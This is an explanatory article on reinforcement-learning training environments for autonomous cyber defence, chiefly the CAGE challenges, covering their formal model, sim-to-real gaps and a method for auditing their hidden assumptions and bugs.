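# Hidden assumptions in cyber-defence training environments and what they teach agents

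## What a cyber-defence training environment is

A cyber-defence training environment, which programmers often call a gym, is software that imitates a computer network under attack so that a program can learn to defend the network by trial and error. The defender (often called blue) faces an attacker (red) that breaks into machines and spreads between them, and some environments add simulated users (green) who do ordinary work. The defender loses points when the attacker makes progress or when users cannot work, and it learns to lose fewer points over thousands of runs.

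The larger aim is autonomous cyber defence. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute use the term for agents that would take over some tasks of human defenders and react to malicious activity at the speed of the attack. Simpler automatic responses already exist in the form of fixed playbooks, which isolate a machine or reset it from a clean image as soon as a known attack pattern appears, without human approval. But as of November 2026, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production whose response policy came from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that most of this research uses. They write that almost all the evidence that such a defender could work comes from simulators and small emulated testbeds. The case for the technology therefore depends on scores from training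 environments, and on what those environments leave out.

### Reinforcement learning

At each step in reinforcement learning, an agent picks an action, then receives an observation, which is some information about what happened in its environment, and a reward, which is a single number. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy, and in this field it is usually a neural network. An episode is one run from a fresh start to a stopping point, for instance 100 steps. The training program runs many episodes and adjusts the network's weights so that actions followed by a higher total reward become more likely. The agent learns from the reward alone, without examples of correct defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop of 25 specialists, gives a typical reward scheme: −2 when the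 attacker compromises a host (a machine on the network), −1 when the defender restores one, and +0.1 when the defender leaves things alone.

A network defender never sees the whole state of its network. The formal model is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which Hicks and colleagues write as the tuple

(S, A, P, R, Ω, O, γ)

- S is the set of states. A state is a complete description of the network at one moment, including which machines the attacker controls.
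- A is the set of actions open to the defender.
- P gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the network passes into state s′ when it is in state s and the defender takes action a.
- R is the set of rewards the defender can receive.
- Ω (omega) is the set of possible observations.
- O gives the probability O(o | s, a) of observation o, given the state and the action.
- γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count against earlier ones.

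"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier. The defender's task is to find the policy with the highest expected value of

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards of successive steps. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, set γ to 1, so that a point lost in the last step of an episode weighs as much as a point lost in the first.

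The tuple has no entry for the attacker. For the defender, the environment is everything else, so P includes the attacker's script, the behaviour of the simulated users and the way the machines work. A defender that trains against one script learns patterns specific to that script along with general facts about network defence, and the mathematics does not separate the two.

### One step of CAGE Challenge 2

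The Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation, or CAGE, is a series of public competitions in which entrants train a defender and the organisers score it. Le and Stadler count more than 35 published methods for the second competition, which is set in a factory network of 13 hosts. The network is divided into three subnets, which are sections with firewalls between them. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own machine, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server on which the factory depends. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) point out in *CybORG++* that two of the 13 are hosts in name only. One is the defender's machine, and the other is User0, the attacker's permanent foothold, which the defender can never clear. Le and Stadler count 11 hosts, the number left without these two. In their model, this small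 network has on the order of 10³⁹ states.

Suppose the attacker has root access (full control) on the user machine User1. From there, it has just exploited a flaw in the enterprise server Ent1 and gained ordinary user access on Ent1.

The step opens with the observation, a string of 52 bits, four for each host. Nyberg and Johnson (2024), in *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks*, explain that two of the four encode the activity seen on the host and two the attacker's level of access. The Alan Turing Institute's *cyborg_plus_plus*, a repaired copy of the environment with a developer guide, lists the five codes that occur:

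| Bits | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0000 | no activity detected |
| 1000 | scan detected |
| 1011 | exploit detected in the previous turn |
| 0011 | exploit detected in an earlier turn |
| 0010 | defender has used Remove (whether or not it worked) |

Ent1 therefore reads 1011. It might not have done, since most exploits have a 95% chance of showing up.

The defender now picks one of 145 actions. Two of them, Sleep and Monitor, need no target. The other 143 come from eleven commands, each of which can target any of the 13 hosts. Analyse inspects a host. Remove ends an intruder's user-level access but not root access, while Restore ends both by resetting the host to a clean state. The remaining eight commands set up decoys, which are fake services that the attacker cannot exploit. In this example, the defender chooses Restore on Ent1.

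The attacker follows a fixed chain: discover the hosts on a subnet, scan one for services, exploit a weakness, escalate to root access, and finally disrupt the operational server. Its next move is to escalate on Ent1. In Le and Stadler's model the defender acts first in every step, so the Restore has already wiped the attacker's access and the escalation fails. The Institute's guide describes the two moves as simultaneous and gives a table of which one prevails, with the same result for this pair. If the defender had chosen Remove instead, the escalation would have succeeded according to the guide, but in Le and Stadler's equations Remove would have cleared the host first. Both groups worked out the rules by examining the environment, perhaps in different versions. Their disagreement over who moves first suggests that the documentation leaves much of the environment's behaviour unspecified.

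Last comes the reward. Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, the organisers' own account, give it as

reward = −0.1 × (h − 1) − s − b − 10i

Here h is the number of ordinary hosts on which the attacker has root access (the −1 is there because the defender is not penalised for User0), s is the number of servers on which the attacker has root access, b is 1 if the defender used Restore, and i is 1 if the attacker disrupted the operational server. In the example the attacker holds User0 and User1 and the defender has used Restore once, so the reward is −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. If the defender had only monitored, the escalation would have succeeded and the attacker would hold a server, so the reward would also be −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. The two choices differ only in later steps, because an attacker left on Ent1 loses the defender another point in each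 step and can move through Ent2, another server, to the operational server, where each disruption loses ten. The defender has to learn that difference from the total rewards of many episodes.

An episode lasts 30, 50 or 100 steps, and the organisers ran 1,000 episodes of each length against each of three scripted attackers. B-line starts with knowledge of the network and takes the shortest route to the operational server, Meander explores each subnet before moving to the next, and Sleep does nothing. The highest possible score is zero. Over 100 steps against B-line, the best entry lost between 11 and 12 points on average, slightly more than the penalty for disrupting the operational server once.

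### The CAGE series and its reference defenders

The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, runs the CAGE challenges. CAGE 1 opened in August 2021. CAGE 2 opened in April 2022 on the same corporate network, with more actions for both sides. CAGE 3, in September 2022, moved to a network of drones with several defenders, and CAGE 4, in February 2024, returned to an enterprise network. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues explain in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* that CAGE 4 uses a team of defenders because a single defender has trouble scaling to a large network. According to TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4*, five defenders each guard their own part of the network, the number of hosts varies between episodes, actions take different lengths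 of time, and simulated users raise false alerts and lose the team points when they cannot work. A score is the mean over 100 episodes of 500 steps against one stock attacker.

Papers that propose a new defender for CAGE 4 mostly compare it with one or both of two earlier ones, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. KEEP represents the network as a graph and applies the same learned functions across its machines, so it can handle a network that changes size. H-MARL Expert divides the decision among a hierarchy of policies. According to Rice and colleagues, these two became the reference defenders because they are the only ones with released code and trained weights. KEEP came fifth of 14 in the competition with −193.68, against −113.81 for the winner, and none of the four teams above it released anything that others could run. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning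 Agents* (2025), the paper behind KEEP, describes it as the highest-placed entry that was not heuristic, which implies that those four all used some hand-written rules. H-MARL Expert appeared after the competition, and its reported −129.53 would have placed it third. When a new method beats both reference defenders, it is still unknown how it would perform against the winner.

### Simulators, emulators and cyber ranges

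CAGE runs on a simulator, a program that only updates variables describing a network, so the step described above involved no real machine. *CybORG* (Standen, Lucas et al., 2021), the paper that introduced the software under the CAGE Challenges, describes each simulated action as a set of preconditions and effects. If the preconditions hold, the program changes the variables. A simulated Restore, for example, rewrites some entries in the program's record of the host. An emulator runs real software on virtual machines, so the same Restore has to rebuild an operating system, which may hang or come back with a service missing. A cyber range is an emulated network that an organisation builds for exercises and tests.

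CybORG's designers planned both a simulator and an emulator. They defined every action twice, once as a change to the simulator's variables and once as a command to real machines. The emulator built networks on Amazon's cloud and attacked them with Metasploit, a standard tool for testing security. The designers intended to train agents in the simulator, test them in the emulator, and correct the simulator wherever the two disagreed. Nyberg and Johnson report that the released CybORG contains only the simulator, and that its developers have confirmed they stopped work on the emulator. Anyone who trains a defender on a CAGE Challenge with the public software and wants to run it on real machines has to set up those machines themselves.

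Agents are trained in simulation because they learn by trial and error, and on a working network each error would be an outage or an intrusion left to run. Real intrusions also do not happen on demand. Standen and colleagues note that recordings of past attacks are no substitute, because a recorded attack cannot respond to the defender's actions as a real attacker would.

Agents also need a lot of experience to train. Rice and colleagues report that KEEP's released training program generates 25 episodes of 500 steps for each policy update, and improvement levels off at 2,000 updates, according to a comment in the code. That is 25 million steps, which would take more than 47 years on a single real network at one step a minute. Speed is also a reason to keep simulators crude. Emerson and colleagues rewrote CAGE 2 without its bulky files and processes, and their version ran up to 1,000 times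 faster than the original when it played many episodes in parallel.

### When a simplification does harm

Every training environment simplifies, and a simplification is harmless until a policy depends on it. For example, a simulated server doesn't need real files if the defender would act the same way, and as well, on a server that had them. Hicks and colleagues warn that an agent that earns its score through a feature the real network lacks may do very well in the simulator but behave poorly and unpredictably outside it. Anyone assessing an environment therefore needs to know which of its simplifications the trained policies rely on. This can't be determined from the simulated score, because the simplifications are present whenever the score is measured.

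In CybORG's first experiment, Standen and colleagues trained 21 attackers in the simulator, on a network with three hosts and no defender, and then ran each of them ten times in the emulator. The attackers succeeded in 139 of the 210 runs, or 66%. Almost half of them never failed, but four failed every time, although all four had counted as successes in the simulator. Occasional failures are normal when attacking real software, but failing every time pointed to a flaw in the simulation. In one failed run, the agent left out the command that routes an attack around the external firewall. The designers thought it had probably learned to rely on a detail in the simulator's observations that was missing from the emulator's, even though the same team had written both to match.

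## Listing an environment's assumptions

Because a simulated score cannot show which simplifications a policy relies on, an audit has to begin with a list of them. The documentation alone won't supply that list, since some behaviour comes from code that nobody described and some from mistakes. The procedure has four steps:

1. Describe the network that the trained defender would have to protect.
2. For each feature of the environment, compare the documentation, the code, the logs of a run and what human operators do.
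3. Write down every difference, including those that look harmless.
4. Sort the differences by where they arise and by whether the makers intended them.

### Specifying the target network

Whether a feature is a simplification depends on which network the environment is compared with. CAGE 2 has the same 13 hosts in every episode, which may be accurate for a small plant whose machines never change but is badly wrong for an office where laptops come and go. An auditor who compares the environment with "real networks" in general can argue that almost any feature is realistic or that it is not.

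Hicks and colleagues recommend that the description cover the network's layout and size, each host's role, what the organisation needs (for example, that user data stays available), which assets matter most, what attackers want and how they work, and what the defenders can and cannot do. They also recommend recording uncertainties, such as how the network may vary and how often the defender's tools misclassify malware. Their advice is for people who build environments, but an auditor has to ask about the same features.

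TTCP supplies much of such a description in CAGE 4's README, the text file that accompanies the code. The environment represents a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Each security zone has one to six servers and three to ten user machines, priorities change as the mission moves through its phases, and the attacker keeps a permanent foothold in a contractor's network that nobody defends. Someone who wanted to protect a hospital would have to put nearly all of this on the list of differences, while someone who ran such a base would list much less.

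### Comparing documentation, code, logs and practice

Comparing an environment's documentation with its code often reveals penalties and rules that a participant could not have known about. For CAGE 4, for example, TTCP warns in its README that Restore has serious consequences for availability, and the README's reward tables list penalties for the team when users cannot work. A reader would conclude that the penalty for a Restore depends only on the work users lose. Rice and colleagues found in the code that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore command, which the reward tables do not mention.

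An audit of the code has to cover everything used to produce a score. Rice and colleagues read the simulator; the scenario, evaluation script and wrappers (which translate between simulator and agent) that the challenge distributes with it; and the defenders' own programs. Two of the six defects in their main list were in KEEP's repository, so an auditor who read only the simulator would have missed them.

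Two descriptions of the same environment sometimes conflict. In the CAGE 2 reward formula of Kiely and colleagues, the defender loses ten points each time the attacker successfully carries out Impact, the command that disrupts the operational server. According to the Alan Turing Institute's guide, the loss continues at every step until the defender restores the server, whether or not the attacker repeats the command. The guide implies that the scripted attackers do repeat it, so the two rules should give similar scores against them. The scores would differ against an attacker that disrupts the server once and moves on. Logging the reward at each step of a short run against such an attacker would show which rule the environment uses.

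The logs that come with an environment may not record enough to identify its assumptions. CAGE 4's evaluation script saves the executed actions and observations at each step, but it saves rewards only as episode totals and does not save which hosts the attacker actually controls. Rice and colleagues built their own recorder to capture what the simulator received, what it did and the true state of the network. They say several defects went unreported for so long because the official logs record too little. In one of these defects, which belongs in the audit of the defender's actions, the simulator deducts reward for Restore commands that it silently drops.

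Logs are also of little use if nobody can reproduce the run. Rice and colleagues fixed the version of every software package, including two whose versions the defenders' repositories don't specify, and seeded the random choices of both the policy and the environment. A two-episode test of KEEP then returned −194 on two different machines, identical to the last printed digit. Without the policy seed, the same command returned −154. Unless runs repeat exactly, an auditor who changes one line of code and sees the score move by 40 points can't tell whether the change caused it.

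Human practice is the hardest of the four to consult, because it isn't in the repository. TTCP maps some of CAGE 4's actions to OpenC2, a standard vocabulary for commands to security tools. Analyse corresponds to "investigate", Remove to "stop" and Restore to "restore". The mapping shows that these actions have counterparts in real operations, but Hicks and colleagues warn that abstractions as coarse as OpenC2 can remove decisions that a defender needs to make. They suggest checking the actions against operational practice and emulated machines. An operator could explain what the word "restore" leaves out, such as whether a rebuild needs the consent of the machine's owner, how old the last clean image usually is, and who checks that the services have come back.

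### The virtualisation gap and the modelling gap

The list soon grows long, and Hicks and colleagues offer a framework for sorting it. The framework came from the online workshop they held in November 2025 with 25 specialists from universities, industry and government. Its three sessions covered the limitations of current environments; how to model, design and test them; and best practice and open problems. In each session, participants answered guiding questions alone on a shared virtual whiteboard, then discussed the answers as a group while facilitators took notes. The organisers later sorted the material by theme, and participants could add to the manuscript.

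The result is useful as the considered judgement of people who build these environments, but the workshop measured nothing. It ran under the Chatham House rule, so the paper attributes no view to any individual, and a reader cannot tell whether two participants or all 25 supported a given recommendation.

The framework splits the sim-to-real gap in two. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network, with its users and attackers, and the real one. The modelling gap arises where that network becomes a learning problem with steps, observations, actions and rewards. Each has parts, which the CAGE Challenges illustrate:

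- Network and hosts (virtualisation). In CAGE 2, an attacker who has exploited a host can always go on to gain root access unless the defender gets there first. Real attempts to escalate sometimes fail.
- Users and threats (virtualisation). CAGE 4's simulated users choose at random between working locally and contacting a service.
- Time (modelling). A Restore in CAGE 4 takes five ticks and an Analyse two, but TTCP's README does not give the length of a tick in minutes, so nobody can compare these durations with those on a real network.
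- Observations (modelling). For each host, CAGE 4's standard observation has one bit for a malicious process and one for a malicious connection.
- Actions (modelling). Human defenders work with command lines and graphical tools. CAGE 2 offers them as 145 fixed choices.
- Rewards (modelling). A Restore in CAGE 2 costs one point on any host, so rebuilding a user's workstation is as expensive as rebuilding the operational server.

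Hicks and colleagues note that training on a real production network, with real users and attackers, would remove the virtualisation gap entirely. This suggests a test for doubtful cases. If a difference would disappear when the same defender was connected to the real network, with the same inputs, commands and reward, it belongs to the virtualisation gap. If it would remain, it belongs to the modelling gap. Some entries need splitting before the test works. For example, most exploits in CAGE 2 have a 95% chance of showing up, which is an assumption about sensors and belongs to the virtualisation gap, but the defender receives the result as four bits per host, which is a modelling choice.

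The sorting matters because the two gaps need different repairs. Moving CAGE 2 onto virtual machines running real software would narrow the virtualisation gap at considerable expense. But if the interface stayed the same, the defender would still see four bits per host and lose one point for rebuilding any host.

### Declared simplifications, undocumented behaviour and errors

Each difference also needs a second label, according to whether the makers meant it and whether they wrote it down.

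A declared simplification is one that the documentation states, like the permanent foothold in CAGE 4. The auditor only has to judge whether it matters for the target network. Undocumented behaviour is something the program does, perhaps on purpose, that the documentation doesn't mention, like the fixed penalty for Restore. A programming error is behaviour that the developers did not intend. To tell the last two apart, the auditor may have to read the code comments or the project's issue tracker, or ask the maintainers. Rice and colleagues found that CAGE 4's maintainers had described its dropping of commands as intended.

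A trained policy adapts to an error as readily as to a design decision, but these labels matter for what people should do next. If behaviour is intended but undocumented, the README should describe it, and old scores remain valid once readers know about it. Correcting an error changes the environment, so scores from before and after the correction may not be comparable.

*CybORG++* is the repaired version of CAGE 2, a popular environment that contained many errors. Emerson and colleagues group the most notable ones into three classes. First, some actions did not work as intended. The program treated the decoy Vsftpd file-transfer server as the decoy Apache web server, another decoy could not be removed from a host, and some exploits failed on hosts they were supposed to work on. Second, the reward was inconsistent because only certain types of exploit reliably triggered the penalty for a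 compromised host. Third, the defender's observations sometimes missed an exploit, so the detection rate was much lower on certain hosts than on others.

These errors affect the actions, rewards and observations, which are everything that passes between a defender and its environment. Emerson and colleagues think the errors probably influenced the strategies of trained defenders. This is plausible, since a defender would have reason to neglect a host whose compromise carries no penalty. But they did not retrain the published defenders on the repaired version, so the size of the effect is unknown.

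### What agreement between two simulators proves

The same project includes MiniCAGE, the fast rewrite of CAGE 2. To check that it behaved like the original, Emerson and colleagues paired each of three simple defenders with two attackers, B-line and Meander. One defender reacted to intrusions with Restore, one relied on decoys and one did nothing. Each pair played 500 episodes of 100 steps in each environment. The total rewards in the two environments had a correlation of 1.00, and the averages agreed within the standard error.

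This is good evidence that MiniCAGE can replace CAGE 2 for defenders like these. Emerson and colleagues also argue that the agents between them explore all the states and actions, which is hard to believe of three simple defenders in an environment with some 10³⁹ states. A learned defender will get into situations that none of them reached. MiniCAGE also replaces the separate decoy commands with a single command per host that automatically sets up the strongest decoy, so a defender never learns to choose between decoys. Matching rewards could not reveal this simplification.

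Most importantly, the comparison was with another simulator, CAGE 2. If CAGE 2 misrepresents real networks, a perfect copy would do so in the same way and still have a correlation of 1.00.

In 1998 and 1999, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the American defence research agency, by mixing attacks into artificial background traffic modelled on that of an Air Force base. In *Testing Intrusion Detection Systems* (2000), John McHugh objected that the laboratory had not published evidence that its artificial traffic resembled real traffic in the respects that matter for false alarms. Without that evidence, nobody could know whether a detector's false-alarm rate in the test would hold on an actual network. The same objection applies to the simulated users, alerts and attackers in a training environment.

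### Seven environments compared

The table below shows the first pass of an audit of seven public environments: the two CAGE Challenges, Microsoft's CyberBattleSim, Yawning Titan and PrimAITE (both supported by Dstl, the British defence laboratory), Cyberwheel (from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States), and NASimEmu (which adds an emulator to an older attack simulator). CyberBattleSim and NASimEmu mainly train attackers, so their actions and observations are those of an intruder.

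| Environment | Actions of the trained agent | What it observes | Attacker | Simulated users | Time | Emulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAGE 2 | Analyse, Remove, Restore or place a decoy on a host | Four bits per host | Three scripts, one of them idle | No user work in the score | One action per step | None released |
| CAGE 4 | As CAGE 2, plus blocking and allowing traffic between zones | Two alert bits per host, firewall settings, mission phase, messages | Script with random choices | On every host | Actions last one to five ticks | None released |
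| CyberBattleSim | Exploit a machine, or log in with stolen credentials | Machines and credentials found so far | The agent in training | None | One action per step | None |
| Yawning Titan | Clean, protect, isolate or reconnect a node; add a decoy node | Configurable, for example which nodes are compromised | Script driven by probabilities | None | Turns | None |
| PrimAITE | Reset or patch machines and services; change firewall rules | State of machines, services and links | Configured pattern of activity for each node | Configured patterns, plus required exchanges of data | Steps | None of its own |
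| Cyberwheel | Place, isolate or remove decoys; isolate or restore hosts | Alerts that pass through simulated detectors | Scripted attack chain; can also learn since version 2.0 | None in the 2024 design | Steps, with some costs that recur | Since version 2.0 |
| NASimEmu | Scan, exploit, gain higher privileges | Properties of hosts found by scanning | The agent in training | None | One action per step | Yes, with the same interface as the simulator |

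Only CAGE 4 and PrimAITE represent the work of users. The other environments that train defenders either use a fixed penalty for the harm an unnecessary shutdown does to users or leave that harm out.

Cyberwheel differs from other simulators in showing the defender only the output of simulated detectors. Each attack generates a basic alert, which the detectors can pass on, suppress or distort, and they can also add false alerts. In *Towards a High Fidelity Training Environment for Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents*, Oesch, Chaulagain and colleagues (2024) criticise existing simulators for drawing observations directly from the state of the network, which makes the agent act as a detector too. Cyberwheel's approach is closer to how a security team works, although its realism depends on how well the simulated detectors match real ones.

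Cyberwheel exists partly because of CAGE 2. As Hicks and colleagues recount, its developers had tried to extend CAGE 2 and ran into six faults:

- They could not easily configure the layout of the network.
- The attackers' behaviour was inadequate.
- There was no emulator.
- There were no tools for visualising a run.
- The design of the observations scaled poorly to larger networks.
- The program contained dead code, meaning code that no longer does anything.

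The layout and the attackers belong to the virtualisation gap, and the observations to the modelling gap. Without an emulator, the developers could not measure either gap. Dead code and the lack of visualisation don't change what an agent learns, but they make an audit slower and errors easier to overlook. Oesch and colleagues also complain that some functions promised in the papers or READMEs of existing simulators do not exist. Rice and colleagues found an example in CAGE 4, where the advertised function for breaking the reward down by host only produces an error.

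A "yes" in the emulator column means that a comparison with real software is possible, but not necessarily that anyone has made one. According to Hicks and colleagues, NASimEmu's simulated attacks have been checked against emulated ones. In 2024, Oesch and colleagues still listed transferring trained agents to an emulator as future work, and ORNL's *Cyberwheel* documentation describes the emulator in version 2.0 as a first iteration.

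For configurable environments, the table describes what the software allows, but an experiment may use much less. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) calls Cyberwheel a high-fidelity simulation but uses it with one router, three subnets and five hosts, a smaller network than CAGE 2's. TTCP also applies the "high-fidelity" label to CybORG. The auditor therefore has to examine the configuration files behind a particular result and can ignore the label.

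### A model row from an audit sheet

An audit sheet has one row for each difference. The example below, set out vertically, concerns Remove in CAGE 2.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Environment | CAGE 2, original version |
| Feature | Remove, after an attack through a service that runs under the root or SYSTEM account |
| Documentation | Remove works if the attacker has exploited the host but has not gained root access (Kiely and colleagues) |
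| Code | Remove fails if the account behind the exploited service is root or SYSTEM (Alan Turing Institute) |
| Logs | To do: let the attacker exploit Ent0, send Remove, and compare the attacker's true access before and after |
| Human practice | An administrator can stop a process whichever account runs it, but would normally rebuild a machine on which an intruder may have had full control |
| Gap | Modelling gap, actions |
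| Kind of finding | Undocumented behaviour, possibly intended |
| Possible consequence | The defender spends a step on Remove and the attacker stays on the host |

The test uses Ent0 because of the Institute's guide, which lists the services on each host and the accounts that run them. Ent0, the three operational hosts and the operational server each offer a single service, a remote login that runs as root. If the guide is right, Remove should always fail on all five. That would be a much larger restriction than Kiely and colleagues' description suggests, and one short run per host would confirm or refute it.

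The guide suggests that the restriction may be intentional. This is plausible, because an intruder who takes over a service with root privileges may well gain those privileges too, and in CAGE 2 only Restore can remove an intruder who has them. The guide also reports finding and correcting an error in the original program, which recorded every Remove as successful, including those that failed. This error has its own row because correcting it made the reports accurate but did not make Remove work on any more hosts.

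## Checking the defender's actions and their timing

For the defender's actions, an audit has to answer five questions:

- Which responses that real defenders use does the environment leave out?
- Can an action fail, and would the defender notice?
- How long does each action take?
- Do the attacker and the defender take turns, and who moves first?
- What happens to a command that arrives while the defender is still busy with an earlier one?

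The CAGE Challenge documentation only partly answers these questions. Le and Stadler disagree with the Alan Turing Institute about who moves first in CAGE 2, and for CAGE 4, outside researchers had to read the code to answer the last question in full.

### Commands without effect in CAGE 2

A list of available actions does not show how a trained defender uses them. Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied two open-source defenders from CAGE 2 in *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*. They tracked host states over 9,000 episodes per defender, as many as in the official evaluation, to see which actions changed anything.

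About 56% of one team's actions were Removes, and almost none of these had any effect. These figures exclude episodes against the idle attacker, so a lack of attacks does not explain them. The reward is a more likely cause. CAGE 2 deducts a point for each Restore but nothing for a Remove, so a Remove on a clean host scores the same as Sleep, the do-nothing action, and training does not favour either. Some of the Removes may also have failed because the attacked service ran as root. This habit would be a bigger problem on a real network, where each needless command could stop a legitimate process by mistake.

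The defenders also seemed to use Restore too often, since between 65% and 70% of Restores went to hosts where a Remove would have been enough. A Remove would have saved a point and, on a real machine, avoided a rebuild. But whether these Restores were mistakes depends on the disputed order of moves. When the attacker is about to try for root access, a Remove is enough under Le and Stadler's rules, but only a Restore works under the Institute's.

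Claypoole and colleagues also object that CAGE 2 allows only one action per step for the whole network. A useless Remove therefore has a hidden drawback even in the simulator, because the defender can't deal with any other host until the next step. CAGE 4 relaxes this limit by having five defenders act in parallel, although each still does one thing at a time.

An auditor can repeat this analysis on any environment that exposes its true state. For each command, the audit sheet should record three counts that the score does not show: how often the defender sends it, how often it changes anything, and how often a milder command would have had the same result.

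### Adding missing responses to CAGE 2

A defender in CAGE 2 can't patch a vulnerable service or unplug a machine from the network, although both are ordinary responses to an intrusion. Tholl, Rivest and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, added three commands to fill this gap:

- Patch makes attacks on a host less likely to succeed. Each host has a patch score between 0 and 1, which is the probability that an attempt to exploit it or to gain root access on it fails. The score starts at 0. Each Patch raises it by 0.3, and each attempt by the attacker lowers it by 0.35.
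- Isolate cuts a host off from the network, so that attacks from it or on it fail. The attacker's existing access survives and becomes usable again when the host reconnects. The defender loses 0.2 points for isolating a user machine, 0.4 for an enterprise host and 0.5 for an operational one.
- Unisolate reconnects the host.

They also removed Monitor, which runs automatically after every step anyway, and all the decoys, which they consider less useful to an autonomous defender than Restore or Remove. The case against decoys is weak, at least inside the simulator, because Claypoole and colleagues found that decoys blocked up to 94% of the exploits that would have given the attacker privileged access immediately.

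Tholl and colleagues then trained defenders in the original and modified environments with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Averaged over ten runs, and allowing for the different reward scales, the defenders learned about equally well in both. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to make an environment more realistic, because it shows that new actions need not ruin training. But Tholl and colleagues removed more commands than they added, so the comparison does not show that a defender can cope with a larger set. They also do not report how often the trained defenders patched or isolated anything, and a policy that ignored all three new commands could have produced a similar learning curve.

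The new commands also introduce simplifications. A real patch permanently closes a particular flaw, whereas this one wears off as the attacker keeps trying. A defender that patches a host at every step loses ground to an attacker that attacks it at every step, because 0.35 is more than 0.3. Tholl and colleagues also do not say whether the penalty for Isolate applies once or for every step that a host stays offline. If it applies once, the defender can unplug the operational server for the rest of the episode and lose only half a point, which is less than the penalty for one Restore. The attacker could then never disrupt the server, but the factory would stand still anyway.

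CAGE 4 also has gaps in its defenders' actions. They can block traffic between whole zones, but TTCP lists no command to patch a service, isolate a single machine or disable a stolen account. An environment shouldn't include every possible response, because a larger set of actions makes a good policy harder to learn. Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with a small set that keeps the structure of the real decisions, then adding detail gradually. An auditor can apply the same criterion by asking whether a competent operator on the target network would often have chosen each missing response.

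### Failure and duration in CAGE 4

TTCP's table of actions for CAGE 4 lists the chance of failure as "None" for every defender action. Actions can still fail when their conditions are not met, for example when a defender tries to place a decoy where a real service is already running. But a Restore on a valid host never fails at random, so a defender never encounters a rebuild that hangs and has no reason to learn to check for one. Remove tries to stop the processes that Monitor has flagged as malicious, so it may run without a fault and still leave behind an intruder that Monitor missed.

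Actions also take time, which they did not in CAGE 2. The unit is the tick, one of the 500 steps in an episode:

| Ticks | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Block or allow traffic | Find hosts; scan a host quickly |
| 2 | Analyse; place a decoy | Gain root access; disrupt or degrade a service |
| 3 | Remove | Scan a host quietly |
| 4 | | Exploit a service |
| 5 | Restore | |

These ticks do not convert into minutes, but an auditor can still compare the ratios between action durations with those on the target network. In CAGE 4, a Restore takes only a quarter longer than an exploit. If exploits on the real network take seconds and rebuilds take hours, the defender has trained with restores that are far too fast relative to exploits.

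CAGE 4 also simplifies by making each action occupy the defender as well as the machine. A human analyst can start a rebuild and handle the next alert while it runs, but a CAGE 4 defender that starts a Restore can do nothing else for five ticks and can't cancel it. The one defender at headquarters covers three subnets with up to 16 hosts each, so while it rebuilds one workstation, it can't respond on as many as 47 other machines.

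### How CAGE 4 drops a command

According to the README, agents must wait until their current action is complete, and only then does the environment prompt them for another. In fact the simulator accepts a command for every agent at every tick. The README does not explain what happens to an agent that fails to wait, and Rice and colleagues worked it out from the code. Suppose the attacker holds two hosts, A and B, in the same zone:

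1. At tick 1, the defender sends a Restore for A. The agent is idle, so the controller (the part of the simulator that runs each tick) stores the command and begins to carry it out. The team pays the one-point Restore charge.
2. At tick 2, the Restore of A is still running, but the policy sends a Restore for B.
3. The controller checks whether the agent already has an action in progress. The code says what to do if it has none, which is to store the new command. It has no "else" branch for a busy agent, so the controller neither queues the command nor rejects it. The command simply disappears.
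4. No error follows, because the check for invalid commands has already run. The official record shows a Sleep for that tick.
5. The simulator adds up the cost of the commands it received, including the Restore of B, and deducts another point.
6. At the end of tick 5, A is clean. The attacker still holds B, and the team has paid for two Restores.

Rice and colleagues confirmed the penalty by sending four Restore actions to an agent that was still carrying out an earlier Restore. Each of the four incurred a one-point penalty, and none changed what the agent did.

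A defender could avoid all this if it could detect when it was busy. The simulator produces that information. CAGE Challenge's official tutorial, *Taking an Action*, lists IN_PROGRESS among the four values that the "success" field of a raw observation can take. But most neural networks need a fixed-length list of numbers as input, and the observation vector that TTCP documents for this purpose has no entry for the busy flag. Rice and colleagues found that all three of the challenge's wrappers that build such vectors leave it out. A defender that relies on them has to track how long its own actions take, which a policy that sees only the current observation can't do.

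Both reference defenders avoid the problem by reading the flag elsewhere in the program. H-MARL Expert's wrapper allows only Sleep while an agent is busy. In the same situation, KEEP's policy returns no action, which its program turns into Monitor. The stock attacker makes the same check and sleeps until it is free. Some other defenders were built less carefully, including at least one language-model defender whose prompt didn't offer Sleep as an action.

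When a participant raised the behaviour of busy agents on the project's issue tracker in April 2024, a maintainer replied that the drop was intended. This is reasonable, since a team in the middle of one job can't always take on another, and the README does state the requirement to wait. Rice and colleagues also call the design sound, but they object that nothing enforces the requirement, breaking it raises no error, and the documented observation hides the information an agent needs to comply.

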